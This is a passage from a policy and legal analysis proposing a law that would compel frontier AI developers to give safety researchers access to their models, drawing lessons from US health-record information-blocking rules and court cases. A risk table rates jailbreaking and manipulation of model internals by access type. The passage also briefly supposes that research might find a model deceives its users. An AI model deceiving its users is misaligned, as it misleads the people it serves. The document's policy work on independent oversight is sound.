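| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreaking | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
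|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
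| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access overall, and queries and test results as among the least dangerous. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

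Some of the ratings would be misleading in a dispute over a particular request. Queries rate "high" for jailbreaking, but every customer can send queries, so admitting one more researcher adds almost nothing to that risk. Manipulation is dangerous because it affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, but researchers who fine-tune a separate copy don't affect those users. Decisions under an access law should therefore depend on how much the researcher's access would add to the existing risk.

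The evidence behind the ratings is also thin. The paper illustrates each risk with a real incident, but most of the incidents did not involve outside evaluators. In one, a former Google employee was charged with stealing trade secrets. In another, thieves took login tokens from a sales chatbot and used them to copy customer data. The LLaMA leak is the only clear case in which a model leaked after a developer gave researchers access, and Meta had sent them the weights. The lack of other cases may mean that controlled access is fairly safe, that few outsiders have had deep access, or that companies keep such incidents quiet.

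For each risk, the paper proposes technical, procedural and contractual measures. Developers would be responsible for the technical ones, such as enclaves, systems that block data exports, and credentials that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would share nearly all the rest, including staff screening, security training, session logs, regular checks on who still has access, and duties to report a breach. Evaluators would have to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. In return, the contract could protect good-faith research from liability.

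Most of this would suit an access law, but two of the proposed contract terms would not. One is a non-compete clause to protect intellectual property. The health data rules forbid such terms in licences, and a researcher who signed one might be unable to take another job in AI. The other prohibits "distillation-style" logging of data during the evaluation. Researchers have to keep a model's answers to support their conclusions, and a developer could claim that a large archive of answers looked like preparation for distillation. A better term would let researchers keep the answers but forbid them to train a competing model on that data.

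### Breaches of health data

Health care has much more experience with compulsory data sharing than AI does, but it is hard to tell how many breaches the sharing has caused. HHS publishes a list of health data breaches that affected at least 500 people. The list gives the type of breach, such as hacking, and the location of the data, such as email or a network server, but has no category for the interfaces through which vendors must share records.

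There is little sign in the overall breach numbers that the duty to share records had a large effect. Large breaches rose from roughly 370 in 2018 to more than 660 in 2020, before the duty took effect in April 2021. From 2021 to 2024 there were a little over 700 a year. If the duty had opened a major new route for criminals, the steepest rise would probably have come after 2021. This is weak evidence, because ransomware and the pandemic also affected the figures, and there might have been fewer breaches without the duty.

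The largest known breach of US health data occurred in February 2024 at Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims. Criminals used a stolen password to enter its systems through a remote access portal that did not require a second form of identification. The breach affected about 190 million people and did not depend on compulsory sharing.

The list also tends to miss the kind of misuse that Epic alleges in its suit against Health Gorilla. A hospital that sends a record to a fake clinic believes it has helped treat a patient, so it has nothing to report until someone uncovers the fraud. The records in that case allegedly left through networks that were working as designed. The sharing rules may have discouraged hospitals from questioning requests, but the Carequality network had been exchanging records for years before the rules took effect.

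An AI access law could avoid this uncertainty by requiring developers to report every serious leak to the regulator and say whether it came through a researcher, customer, contractor or employee. If the regulator heard only about leaks through researchers, it could not tell whether researchers were riskier than the people who already had access.

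## How the health data rules have been enforced

The ban on information blocking took effect for health record vendors in April 2021. By early December 2026 the government had apparently not announced any fines, though it may have undisclosed cases under way. An AI developer tempted to refuse a researcher would have the same reason as these vendors to want to know the penalty for a wrongful refusal.

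### From the Cures Act to the first notices

ONC opened an online portal for complaints in April 2021 and had received 923 submissions by early 2024, according to its *Perspectives on Information Blocking* (2024). OIG, however, could not fine anybody until September 2023.

The health department had still not penalised anyone when it announced a crackdown in September 2025. Officials promised more resources and said they would use "all available authorities".

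On 11 February 2026 the National Coordinator, Thomas Keane, said that ONC had begun sending some developers of certified software notices about possible information blocking (Fierce Healthcare, *500M records exchanged through TEFCA, federal health IT office boasts*, 2026). The Sequoia Project points out that these notices are not penalties. They can lead to a corrective action plan, loss of certification, or referral to OIG. Two days after Keane's speech, the law firm Holland & Knight alerted its clients that enforcement was "officially here" (Pitman and Franco, *The Wait Is Over*, 2026).

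In March Keane told a Senate subcommittee that ONC had passed complaints about companies to OIG, which was investigating them. Healthcare Dive reported that no penalty had followed by then and that neither agency would name the companies. Keane said ONC assumes that "everybody wants to be a good actor", so it first tells a company what it seems to be doing wrong, and moves to a formal notice and a referral only if that fails.

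There is no public sign of a penalty since then. OIG's web page on information blocking, updated on 27 May 2026, explains how an investigation works but mentions no completed case. OIG gathers documents and interviews people, then must let the company discuss the findings before demanding payment. The company can then appeal. A case referred in early 2026 could easily still be in this process.

HHS has done better at enforcing a simpler rule, the right of patients under HIPAA to see their own records. Its Office for Civil Rights announced another settlement over this right on 27 August 2026, although Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, notes that such announcements have become much rarer since early 2025. The office can prove a typical case with two dates, the day the patient asked and the day the records arrived. In an information blocking case, OIG has to establish what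 the company should have known and address any of the ten exceptions the company claims.

### What 2,450 complaints can show

By the end of March 2026, ONC had logged 1,792 possible claims of information blocking. Of these, 1,407 named health care providers, 293 named developers of certified software and 19 named networks or exchanges. Patients made 1,096 of the claims (ONC, *Information Blocking Claims*, 2026). The total had reached 2,450 by October, according to *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026).

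Complaints have become much more frequent. ASTP (2025) counted 1,336 possible claims between the portal's opening and the end of August 2025, or about 25 a month. ONC received about 65 a month over the next seven months, and at least 100 a month between April and October 2026. The increase began with the crackdown, so the most likely explanation is that more people heard about the portal or thought it worth using. Surveys from the same period suggest that blocking itself was becoming less common.

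The claims in the count are allegations, and ONC warns that logging a claim does not mean anyone has investigated it. ONC's analysts work out who is complaining about whom from what the complainant wrote. Some of the 1,407 claims against providers will be about doctors who lawfully withheld a record, and others about clinics that lost the request.

The figures also don't show that providers block more data than vendors do. Patients deal with their doctor's office and may never learn which company made the software. If a vendor charges a hospital so much for exporting records that the hospital gives up, the patient will probably complain about the hospital. One vendor's pricing can also affect hundreds of hospitals but lead to one complaint or none.

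The organisations best placed to notice blocking by vendors hardly use the portal. Olsen reported that 71 percent of health information exchanges told ONC in 2025 that they had experienced at least one instance of possible blocking. Yet exchanges and networks together submitted seven claims in the portal's first five years, compared with 123 from health IT developers, many of which need access to other companies' systems.

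*The Block Stops Here!* (2025), a policy paper by the health care consultancies AVIA and Leavitt Partners, suggests that organisations hesitate to report others they do business with. An exchange that reports a vendor will need that vendor's cooperation again the following week. A safety researcher who hopes to study a developer's next model would be in much the same position, so a regulator that waited for complaints would miss many wrongful refusals. This is another reason to make developers send the regulator a copy of each refusal.

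The claims are still useful for choosing what to investigate. If twelve unconnected clinics describe the same fee from the same vendor, OIG has good reason to ask for the vendor's contracts. OIG gives priority to conduct that harmed patients or could have, seriously hindered a provider's care, lasted a long time, caused financial loss, or was done with actual knowledge. An AI regulator would need a different list, because a blocked study rarely injures anyone directly. It could start with refusals that stopped research on severe dangers and developers that refuse unusually often.

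### Fines, lost certification and payment cuts

The $1 million maximum fine for developers and networks applies to each violation. The regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile) defines a violation as a "practice" that constitutes information blocking, so OIG counts practices rather than patients or records. A vendor that reviews 40 apps separately and wrongly rejects each one has probably committed 40 violations, while a vendor that sets one unlawful fee for all its customers may have committed only one, even though the fee obstructs far more people. The Cures Act partly corrects for this by requiring the government to consider how many patients and providers the blocking affected, and for how long, when setting the fine. But these factors cannot raise the fine for a single violation above $1 million.

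Losing certification could hurt a vendor much more. More than 20 federal programmes rely on certified software, according to ONC's *Justification of Estimates to the Appropriations Committee* (2026), and a hospital without it can lose part of its Medicare payments. Many customers of a decertified vendor would have to leave.

Decertifying a large vendor would also hurt its customers, which makes the threat hard to believe. If ONC decertified Epic's software, thousands of doctors who had done nothing wrong would have to change systems or accept lower payments, and a rushed change would put some patients at risk. ONC could plausibly decertify a small vendor or a single product, but it is more likely to insist on a corrective action plan for a dominant company.

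Providers that block information lose payments instead of paying fines. A hospital loses three quarters of the scheduled increase in its Medicare inpatient rates. If Medicare pays it $100 million a year for inpatient care and rates are due to rise by 3 percent, it loses $2.25 million. The loss is the same for one unlawful refusal as for a thousand, so the sanction may be too harsh for an isolated case and too weak for a policy of refusing competitors. Clinicians lose their status as meaningful users of electronic records for the period in question, which can lower their Medicare pay.

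Reynolds adds that ONC will publish a sanctioned clinician's name and address and what the clinician did. Publicity costs the government very little. It would probably work well against AI developers too, since they want customers and politicians to trust their safety claims.

Private lawsuits have so far achieved more than any of these sanctions. Real Time sued under Maryland law and obtained an order against PointClickCare's lockouts in about six months. A fine would have gone to the government and might have left the lockouts in place.

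AVIA and Leavitt Partners propose letting individuals bring cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as whistleblowers can under the federal False Claims Act. If the reward were 20 percent, a person who proved one violation would get at most $200,000, which might not cover the legal fees. The proposal would work better against a company with dozens of violations. An AI researcher would usually want access more than a reward, so a right to ask a court to order access would be more useful.

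### Whether withholding data pays

A vendor that cares only about money will withhold data if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a vendor sells a screening tool and can earn an extra $1 million a year by shutting out a better one. If it expects to do this for five years, it expects to gain $5 million.

The table gives the expected fine if OIG imposes the maximum for each violation:

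| Chance of a fine | 1 violation | 10 violations | 50 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $5 million | $25 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |

With one violation, the vendor profits from withholding data even if it is certain to pay the maximum fine. With ten, it expects to lose money only if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 50 percent. With 50, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough. The vendor's incentive to comply therefore depends as much on how OIG counts violations as on how often it catches violators.

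The chance that a claim leads to a fine has been low. If one in a hundred of the 293 claims against certified developers had led to a fine, there would have been about three fines by March 2026. The public record understates the risk a vendor faces today, because some claims were unfounded, some were about conduct from before OIG could fine anyone, and others may still be under investigation. But it gives a vendor little reason to put the chance near 50 percent.

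Delay reduces the cost of the fine further. If the vendor can earn 8 percent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only about $680,000 today to pay a $1 million fine in five years. It also profits from the blocking in the meantime.

The risk of losing certification changes the result, at least for small vendors. If losing it would cost the vendor $100 million in business, a 5 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $5 million, which equals the whole gain. An investigation also brings legal bills and awkward questions from customers. Most companies do not decide whether to obey the law by multiplying probabilities, and many will comply because their lawyers tell them to. The calculation therefore describes the kind of company that sanctions most need to deter, rather than the average one.

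For AI developers, the gain from refusing access is harder to estimate, because a developer may not know in advance what a research team will find. A finding that a new model deceives its users might cost the developer far more than $5 million if it came out in the week of the launch. A legislature could respond by raising the maximum fine, but with a 10 percent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed ten times the gain. If the fine for a mistaken refusal were that large, a cautious developer might give a dangerous version of its model to somebody who should not have it.

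A small fine for a first mistake and a large one for continued refusal would be better. A regulator could order access and then charge the developer $1 million for each day it disobeyed, much as the FRONTIER Act bill would. Refusal of a formal order would be hard to miss, so punishment would be close to certain, and 50 days of defiance would cost $50 million.

### Why the fines have not come

Late rules fully explain the lack of fines before September 2023. An access law would run the same risk if the legislature left an agency to define the penalties. The legislature could avoid this by setting the penalties in the statute, with a date when they take effect even if the agency hasn't finished its guidance. Developers would then want the guidance as much as researchers did.

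HHS has said that allegations are hard to pursue because the Cures Act is vague. This is partly fair, since the Act left ONC to define reasonable conduct and ONC came to doubt its own wording of the infeasibility exception. AVIA and Leavitt Partners add that ONC's published answers do not bind OIG, so companies cannot fully rely on them. OIG issues formal advisory opinions on health care fraud, but nobody has a comparable power for information blocking.

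But vagueness makes only some cases hard. Two courts applied the exceptions to PointClickCare and found the answer clear enough for an injunction. OIG could have started with equally blatant cases. "Good-faith safety research" will be at least as vague as "reasonable and necessary", so the same difficulty would arise with AI. The remedy is probably to give developers some simple duties that the regulator can enforce first. For example, it can check whether a developer answered a request on time without knowing anything about the model.

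Dividing the work among ONC, OIG and CMS also slows enforcement, and the Office for Civil Rights and the Federal Trade Commission can become involved. But a case against a vendor needs only ONC and OIG, and ONC can act on certification by itself. An access law could give all the work to one regulator, although export controls and weapons research would still involve other parts of the government.

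Staffing is a more serious problem. OIG may spend about four fifths of its money only on Medicare and Medicaid. The rest, $93.5 million in 2026, has to cover information blocking as well as oversight of medical research, children's programmes and much else. OIG asked for money to begin enforcing the ban in its 2022 budget request, but Congress gave it less than it requested for this part of its budget that year and in each of the next three. In 2025 the health secretary transferred a one-off extra $2.6 million to OIG for information blocking. That would cover about ten people for a year, based on the average cost of pay and benefits in OIG's 2027 budget request.

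The same request projects OIG's smallest workforce in two decades. ONC's staff fell from 190 in the 2025 budget year to an expected 160 in 2026, and the President asked for 140 in 2027. About seven months after HHS promised more resources for reviewing claims and coordinating enforcement, ONC told Congress that the lower budget would mean fewer people to do that work. Congress may not agree to the cut, since it gave ONC more than twice what the President requested for 2026.

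The shortage looks like a matter of priorities, because fixing it would take little money. AVIA and Leavitt Partners want OIG to have at least five people working only on information blocking. If five investigators had split the 293 claims against certified developers equally, each would have had about a dozen new ones a year. Some would take months, but investigators could rule out many with a few phone calls. Presidents of both parties inherited the ban, and neither administration paid for a permanent team to enforce it.

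That, together with ONC's preference for persuasion, seems to be the best explanation for the years since 2023. Both would threaten an access law. The investigators would need to understand AI models, and the companies that build them can pay such people far more than a government can. Officials who want the country's AI industry to beat foreign rivals may also be reluctant to punish it. A levy on developers could protect the budget from yearly cuts, but it would not make a reluctant official open a case. If researchers had a right to go to court, enforcement would at least not depend entirely on the government's willingness to act.

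Secrecy does more to explain why outsiders know so little about the delay than to explain the delay itself. The Cures Act bars ONC from disclosing information that could identify the source of a complaint, except where carrying out the Act's purposes requires it. This protection is sensible because a small company could suffer if its vendor learned that it had complained. In a small market, even naming the accused company might reveal who had complained. But the Act does not stop ONC or OIG from publishing how many investigations they have opened, how many they have closed, and why. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OIG found that most of the accused had done nothing wrong or never investigated them.

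With AI companies, trade secrets and national security would be further reasons to keep enforcement cases confidential. But a fine deters other companies only if they hear about it. An access law could require the regulator to publish the number of cases at each stage every three months, and to name a developer once it receives a formal order.

### Less blocking without fines

Defenders can argue that the rules have worked anyway. The share of health information exchanges reporting possible blocking fell from more than 90 percent in 2019, before the ban took effect, to 71 percent in 2025.

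Hospitals report an even larger improvement. Only 19 percent perceived any possible blocking in 2025, less than half the share in 2021, according to ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026). ONC found that hospitals' complaints about other providers had already begun to fall in 2022, before OIG could fine vendors and before any payment cuts existed.

This timing is good evidence that something other than actual penalties improved conduct, possibly the ban itself. A hospital's lawyers would have told staff in 2021 to stop refusing routine requests, and a vendor expecting fines soon had reason to rewrite its contracts early. The exceptions probably also helped by showing honest companies which refusals were permitted.

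But exchanging health records was already getting easier before the ban. ONC's *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (2025) found that hospitals' participation in data exchange had more than tripled in a decade, and that 76 percent could send, receive, find and integrate outside records by 2025. Better technology and federal payments drove much of this growth, which started around 2014. Hospitals that can get records easily have less reason to suspect anyone of blocking them.

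The surveys also record only perceptions, as ONC's *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations’ Experiences* acknowledges, and hospitals may miss some blocking. Earlier ONC research found that hospitals whose vendors had small market shares were more likely to perceive blocking. Customers of a dominant vendor can easily exchange records with one another, so they may not notice how hard it is for a rival's software to connect. Neither survey covered the small companies that compete with vendors, although ONC's worries about the infeasibility exception mostly concerned those companies.

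A fairer test would compare companies the ban covers with similar ones it does not. If exchanges reported that certified developers had improved much more than uncertified ones since 2021, the law would explain most of the improvement, while equal gains would point to technology instead. ONC could also compare hospitals, which risk payment cuts, with laboratories and other providers for which HHS has still not set any penalty.

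## Whether the lessons carry over from records to models

The case for copying the health data rules rests on an analogy. Congress had reasons to make vendors and hospitals share records, and supporters of an access law think that similar reasons apply to frontier developers and their models. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. The holder controls something that others need.
2. The holder gains by withholding it.
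3. Voluntary sharing falls short.
4. Withholding harms third parties.
5. Access can be safe enough.
6. A regulator can tell good refusals from bad ones.

If all six claims are true, a law should require access and excuse only certain refusals. The argument also assumes that no less burdensome measure would work as well. People who prefer audits or liability would dispute that.

### Control, motive and voluntary sharing

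Record vendors control patient information that others need. A doctor who wants to know which drugs a patient takes cannot use another patient's record instead. How much researchers depend on AI developers varies with the question they are studying. Someone investigating how training teaches models to refuse requests can often use an open model, but someone who suspects that a particular closed model deceives its users has to study that model.

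Access alone helps a researcher less than it helps a doctor. Hospital staff can read a record the day it arrives, but a university team may lack the computing power or the people to use a model. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of global AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

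The motive for withholding is better documented in health care, where exchanges reported more blocking in regions with stronger competition between vendors. Embarrassing findings and leaked secrets would hurt an AI developer, but it benefits when an outsider reports a flaw before criminals exploit it. It is therefore likely to admit some researchers and exclude others, rather than refuse everyone. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could favour less threatening projects, but did not establish how often they did.

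Evidence that voluntary sharing falls short is also thinner for AI than for health records. In 2024 none of the six developers that Harrington and Vermeulen examined shared information about how people used its models. Two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had resorted to the EU's platform law to ask Microsoft for data on how the public used its Copilot assistant. Hatheway reports that independent organisations without a relationship with a lab still often cannot get full access to models and training data. These accounts describe the problem but don't measure how common it is, whereas ONC could cite surveys of health information exchanges. A government could survey AI researchers every year for very little money.

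### Harm to patients and harm to strangers

When a hospital withholds a record, the next doctor may repeat a test or prescribe a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The harm is usually modest, but it happens to a particular person, who may notice and complain.

A refused study does harm only if it would have found a serious flaw, the developer would have missed that flaw, and somebody would have fixed it once researchers reported it. Suppose the chances of these are 10%, 50% and 60% in turn. Then only three refusals in a hundred would leave a flaw in place that research would have removed. Those three could matter a great deal in a model with millions of users, but the people affected would never learn that a study might have protected them, so a regulator cannot expect the public to report the harm the way patients do.

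Neither leaked health records nor stolen model weights can be recalled, but they put different people at risk. A leaked record mainly harms the person it describes, and the hospital can warn that person. Thieves could use stolen weights to attack anyone, so nobody can list the people to warn. Patients also get better care in return for the risk to their records, whereas someone attacked with a stolen model may never have used it.

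But most of what researchers need does not require a copy of the weights, so access can usually be safe enough.

### Common standards and a handful of companies

The weakest premise, even for health data, is that a regulator can tell justified refusals from unjustified ones. ONC came to suspect record vendors of misusing the infeasibility exception.

Health regulators can also test compliance more easily than an AI regulator could. Record systems increasingly use a common standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which defines how programs request and receive health data. An investigator can check a vendor's claim that its interface works by connecting a test program. Model access has few such standards. The Access Levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues describe what a researcher should be able to do, but not the format in which a server should return a model's activations.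 A developer could provide activations in a form that takes a team months to decipher, and an investigator would have no agreed test to show that this was unreasonable.

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than health regulators do. ONC estimated that its proposed cuts to certification would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That implies roughly 350 certified developers, and health regulators also have thousands of hospitals and clinics to watch. A small team of officials could get to know every frontier AI developer and read every refusal to give researchers access.

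Having so few companies also causes problems. The regulator would have few other refusals to compare each one with, and a single developer's refusal would keep researchers from studying a large share of frontier models. Each company could also afford to fight the regulator for years. Because refusals would be hard to judge, duties that are easy to check, such as deadlines, are even more important than in health care.

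### Patients have a claim that researchers lack

When Congress passed the Cures Act, patients already had a legal right under HIPAA to see their records. Those records describe the patient's own body, and a vendor stores them for a clinic. Researchers have no comparable claim to a model, which the developer built at its own expense.

The public's interest in safety could justify access instead. Hatheway points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration, because society does not rely on them to judge the risks of their own drugs. But this shows only that somebody other than the developer should check its models, and a government inspector could do that. Justifying access for independent researchers also requires arguing that they will ask questions officials neglect and publish answers officials might prefer to keep quiet. That is plausible,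 but it supports letting many researchers get access rather than giving each researcher a right to study any model.

Patients do not have to explain why they want their records, and their right covers nearly everything in them. Researchers have no comparable claim to AI models, so those who want more access than ordinary queries provide should get only what their project requires.

### Compelled access as a taking of property

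The lack of a prior claim also makes an access law easier to challenge in court. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation.

The most threatening precedent for compelled access is a Supreme Court ruling on a California rule that let union organisers enter farms for limited periods to talk to workers. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, explains that the Court treated this access as a taking of property in itself because it interfered with the owners' right to exclude people. A developer could argue that researchers resemble the organisers, since both are private outsiders whom the government lets in against the owner's wishes.

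The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* also contains the best reply. The government may require access as a condition of certain benefits, so health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer doubted that this exception would protect every inspection. His examples included food and preschool inspections, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's environmental law blog.

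An access law could try to use the exception, but researchers are not government inspectors, and the US has no formal licence for frontier models to attach the condition to. Congress could instead attach it to a new benefit, such as eligibility for federal contracts or some protection from lawsuits. If a public body approved each project on public safety grounds, the researchers would also look more like inspectors.

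A case about car dealers is closer to health data. Dealers keep customer and sales data in software from specialised vendors, some of which had stopped dealers from sharing that data with other companies. A 2019 Arizona law banned such restrictions, limited the vendors' charges to their direct costs and required a standard framework for sharing, as summarised in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *CDK Global LLC v. Brnovich* (2021). The vendors claimed that the law let outsiders occupy their property.

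The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California as well as Arizona, disagreed. It found that a duty to share information was not a physical invasion, and it noted that the vendors had chosen to license their software to dealers. This decision should help a researcher who wants to query a model that the developer already sells, but it is less helpful to one who wants to see internals that no customer can see. The dealers also had their own claim to the data, and the vendors did not argue that the law took their trade secrets.

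### Trade secrets

AI developers would probably argue that mandatory access is a taking of their trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade secret law is often the only intellectual property protection they have. Copyright, for example, requires a human author, and a mathematical process produces a model's weights. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets.

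In that case, Monsanto had given the government secret data to register its pesticides. The Court found that the company could reasonably expect secrecy only for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed it. Monsanto bore the risk of disclosure for any data it submitted while the law gave notice that officials might disclose it.

Courts normally decide such cases by considering the rule's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Judge Torruella (2002), in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, applied this test to a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. Torruella concluded that publication would let competitors copy brands worth billions of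 dollars, and the First Circuit upheld an order blocking the law.

Texas required similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential, and the tobacco companies complied without challenging its law. An access law should include the same protection. If researchers promise to keep a model's design confidential, the developer still has its secret and can sue anyone who leaks it. The comparison is imperfect because the companies in Texas gave their secrets to the state, not to private researchers. A developer could reasonably argue that each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely.

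Researchers also have to publish their findings. A legislature could declare that a model's dangerous behaviour is not a trade secret, but a court might reject this. Judge Torruella held that a state cannot abolish existing property rights simply by redefining them. The declaration is easiest to defend for behaviour that any user could observe. It is harder to defend for findings that depend on the model's internals, and researchers may have to describe the danger without revealing how the model works.

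Health regulators faced a similar choice. The R Street Institute (2019), a Washington think tank, asked ONC to declare categorically that the technical elements needed to exchange records were not trade secrets. ONC's licensing exception does not go that far.

Supporters of an access law can argue that the government may set conditions for selling a product. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski points to older Supreme Court cases that put the public's right to know above trade secrets. In one, from 1919, the Court said a manufacturer has "no constitutional right to sell goods without giving to the purchaser fair information". But in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, Judge Torruella thought that fair information might be less than a complete list of ingredients. Judge Selya, concurring, thought the Massachusetts law also placed an unconstitutional condition on doing business in the state. A court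 could therefore still strike down a law that made access a condition of sale.

Musser suggests sending claims for compensation to arbitration. The Supreme Court accepted such a system for pesticides. Massachusetts gave tobacco companies no way to claim compensation, and a court struck down its whole statute. With arbitration, a developer that proved a loss would get money, and researchers would probably keep their access. The loss should usually be small if the information stayed confidential.

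The law should also apply only to models released after it passes, so that developers know the terms before they invest in a release. Legislators who plan to require access later should be careful how much secrecy they promise now. According to an article in Lawfare, blanket protection for trade secrets in current AI bills could make stricter disclosure rules harder to defend, because companies would come to expect secrecy.

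### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things as well as its power to silence them. In December 2025 xAI made this argument, along with a takings claim, against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains personal information.

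The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them:

- Strict scrutiny: the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Laws rarely survive this test.
- *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech: the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
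- *Zauderer*, for factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures: the law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied *Central Hudson* and refused to suspend California's AB 2013. The ruling gives the law's defenders little reassurance, because he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its speech claim, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), and its takings claim also lacked detail. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*,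 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that the law forces developers to reveal valuable secrets.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A broad ruling for the company could endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California told Transformer that the state would probably win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, which argues that large developers act as gatekeepers of information about their systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

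An access law should be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013, because it mainly requires developers to let researchers run tests, and the researchers report the results themselves. The car software vendors in Arizona also pleaded a First Amendment claim, but it was not among the claims that the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona let proceed in *CDK Global LLC v. Brnovich* (2020). A developer might still argue that a model's answers are the developer's own speech and that the law forces it to produce them, but that argument looks weak when the developer sells answers to anyone who pays.

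Reporting duties are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another that required online services to assess how their products might harm children. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. A law should be fairly safe if it requires a developer to report how many researchers it refused, but not if it requires the developer to publish an opinion on whether its model threatens society. An access law should also state that its other parts survive if a court strikes down the reporting duties.

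### Costs, friendly researchers and false reassurance

Even a lawful mandate might do more harm than good. Compliance costs burden small companies most. ONC hoped to save each record developer 4,000 hours, or about two people's work for a year. That is a tenth of the staff at a company of 20 but a trivial share at one of 5,000. US state laws mostly avoid this problem by applying only above high thresholds for computing power, spending or revenue. CSIS notes that the EU's thresholds are lower and that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. An access law could include a similar power to cover the rare small developer with a dangerous model, and could pay some of that developer's compliance costs.

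Large developers have a better objection, which is that the engineers who can help outsiders study a model's internals may be the same people who work on its safety. Suppose five of them work full time supporting ten research groups of three people each. The 30 outsiders would make up for the lost work if, on average, each were at least a sixth as useful as one of the engineers. This calculation overstates the mandate's net benefit, because the outsiders would otherwise have done other research, some of it also on safety. The loss could be serious in the weeks before a release, when safety staff are busiest, so the law could let developers schedule deep-access projects around those weeks.

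A mandate also would not make researchers fully independent. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the labs it works with, and that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. With a legal right to access, researchers would not have to please a developer to get in, but they might still hope for its credits or a job there. Public computing grants would make them less dependent on the credits, but little can be done about the hope of a job.

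False reassurance is harder to prevent. A developer could advertise that 40 independent teams had studied its model, even if most of them had only sent ordinary queries and found little. Hatheway argues that independent evaluation builds trust, and cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 percent of people were wary of AI. But trust is good only if it is warranted. The law could require developers who cite outside research in their advertising to say what access the researchers had and to link to all the published results. This would also be compelled speech, but courts most readily accept such duties when they correct potentially misleading advertising.

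Giving researchers access also does not oblige anyone to act on what they find. Hatheway says government testing is not meaningful oversight if it has no consequences. The same criticism applies to independent research, unless the regulator has to respond to serious findings.

### What the alternatives would supply

Defenders of voluntary programmes value their flexibility. A developer can start one in weeks, change it when a risk appears, and try a new form of access without committing to dozens of other groups. Because the developer consents, there is no taking. CSIS found that companies prefer flexible frameworks that let them decide according to their own products and business models, but cautions that this does not necessarily mean they want less safety. Voluntary programmes would give plenty of access to researchers whom developers like, but not to a team that had embarrassed the company.

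Officials who can handle classified evidence about weapons would run government tests, and compulsory tests would fit the Supreme Court's exception for inspections better than access for private researchers would. But the current federal tests are voluntary and focus on national security, and the public may never learn the results. Hatheway wants independent institutes to also study matters such as privacy and the spread of false information.

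Paid auditors with access to a developer's internal records would make regular checks, and a contract can protect the developer's secrets. But their audits would produce little research on dangers the audit standard doesn't cover.

Liability would make developers pay for the harm their models cause and leave them to decide how to prevent it. Musser recommends that regulators consider liability and numerical performance standards partly because neither requires a company to reveal its secrets. A developer facing large claims would have a reason to look for flaws, and might invite outsiders to help.

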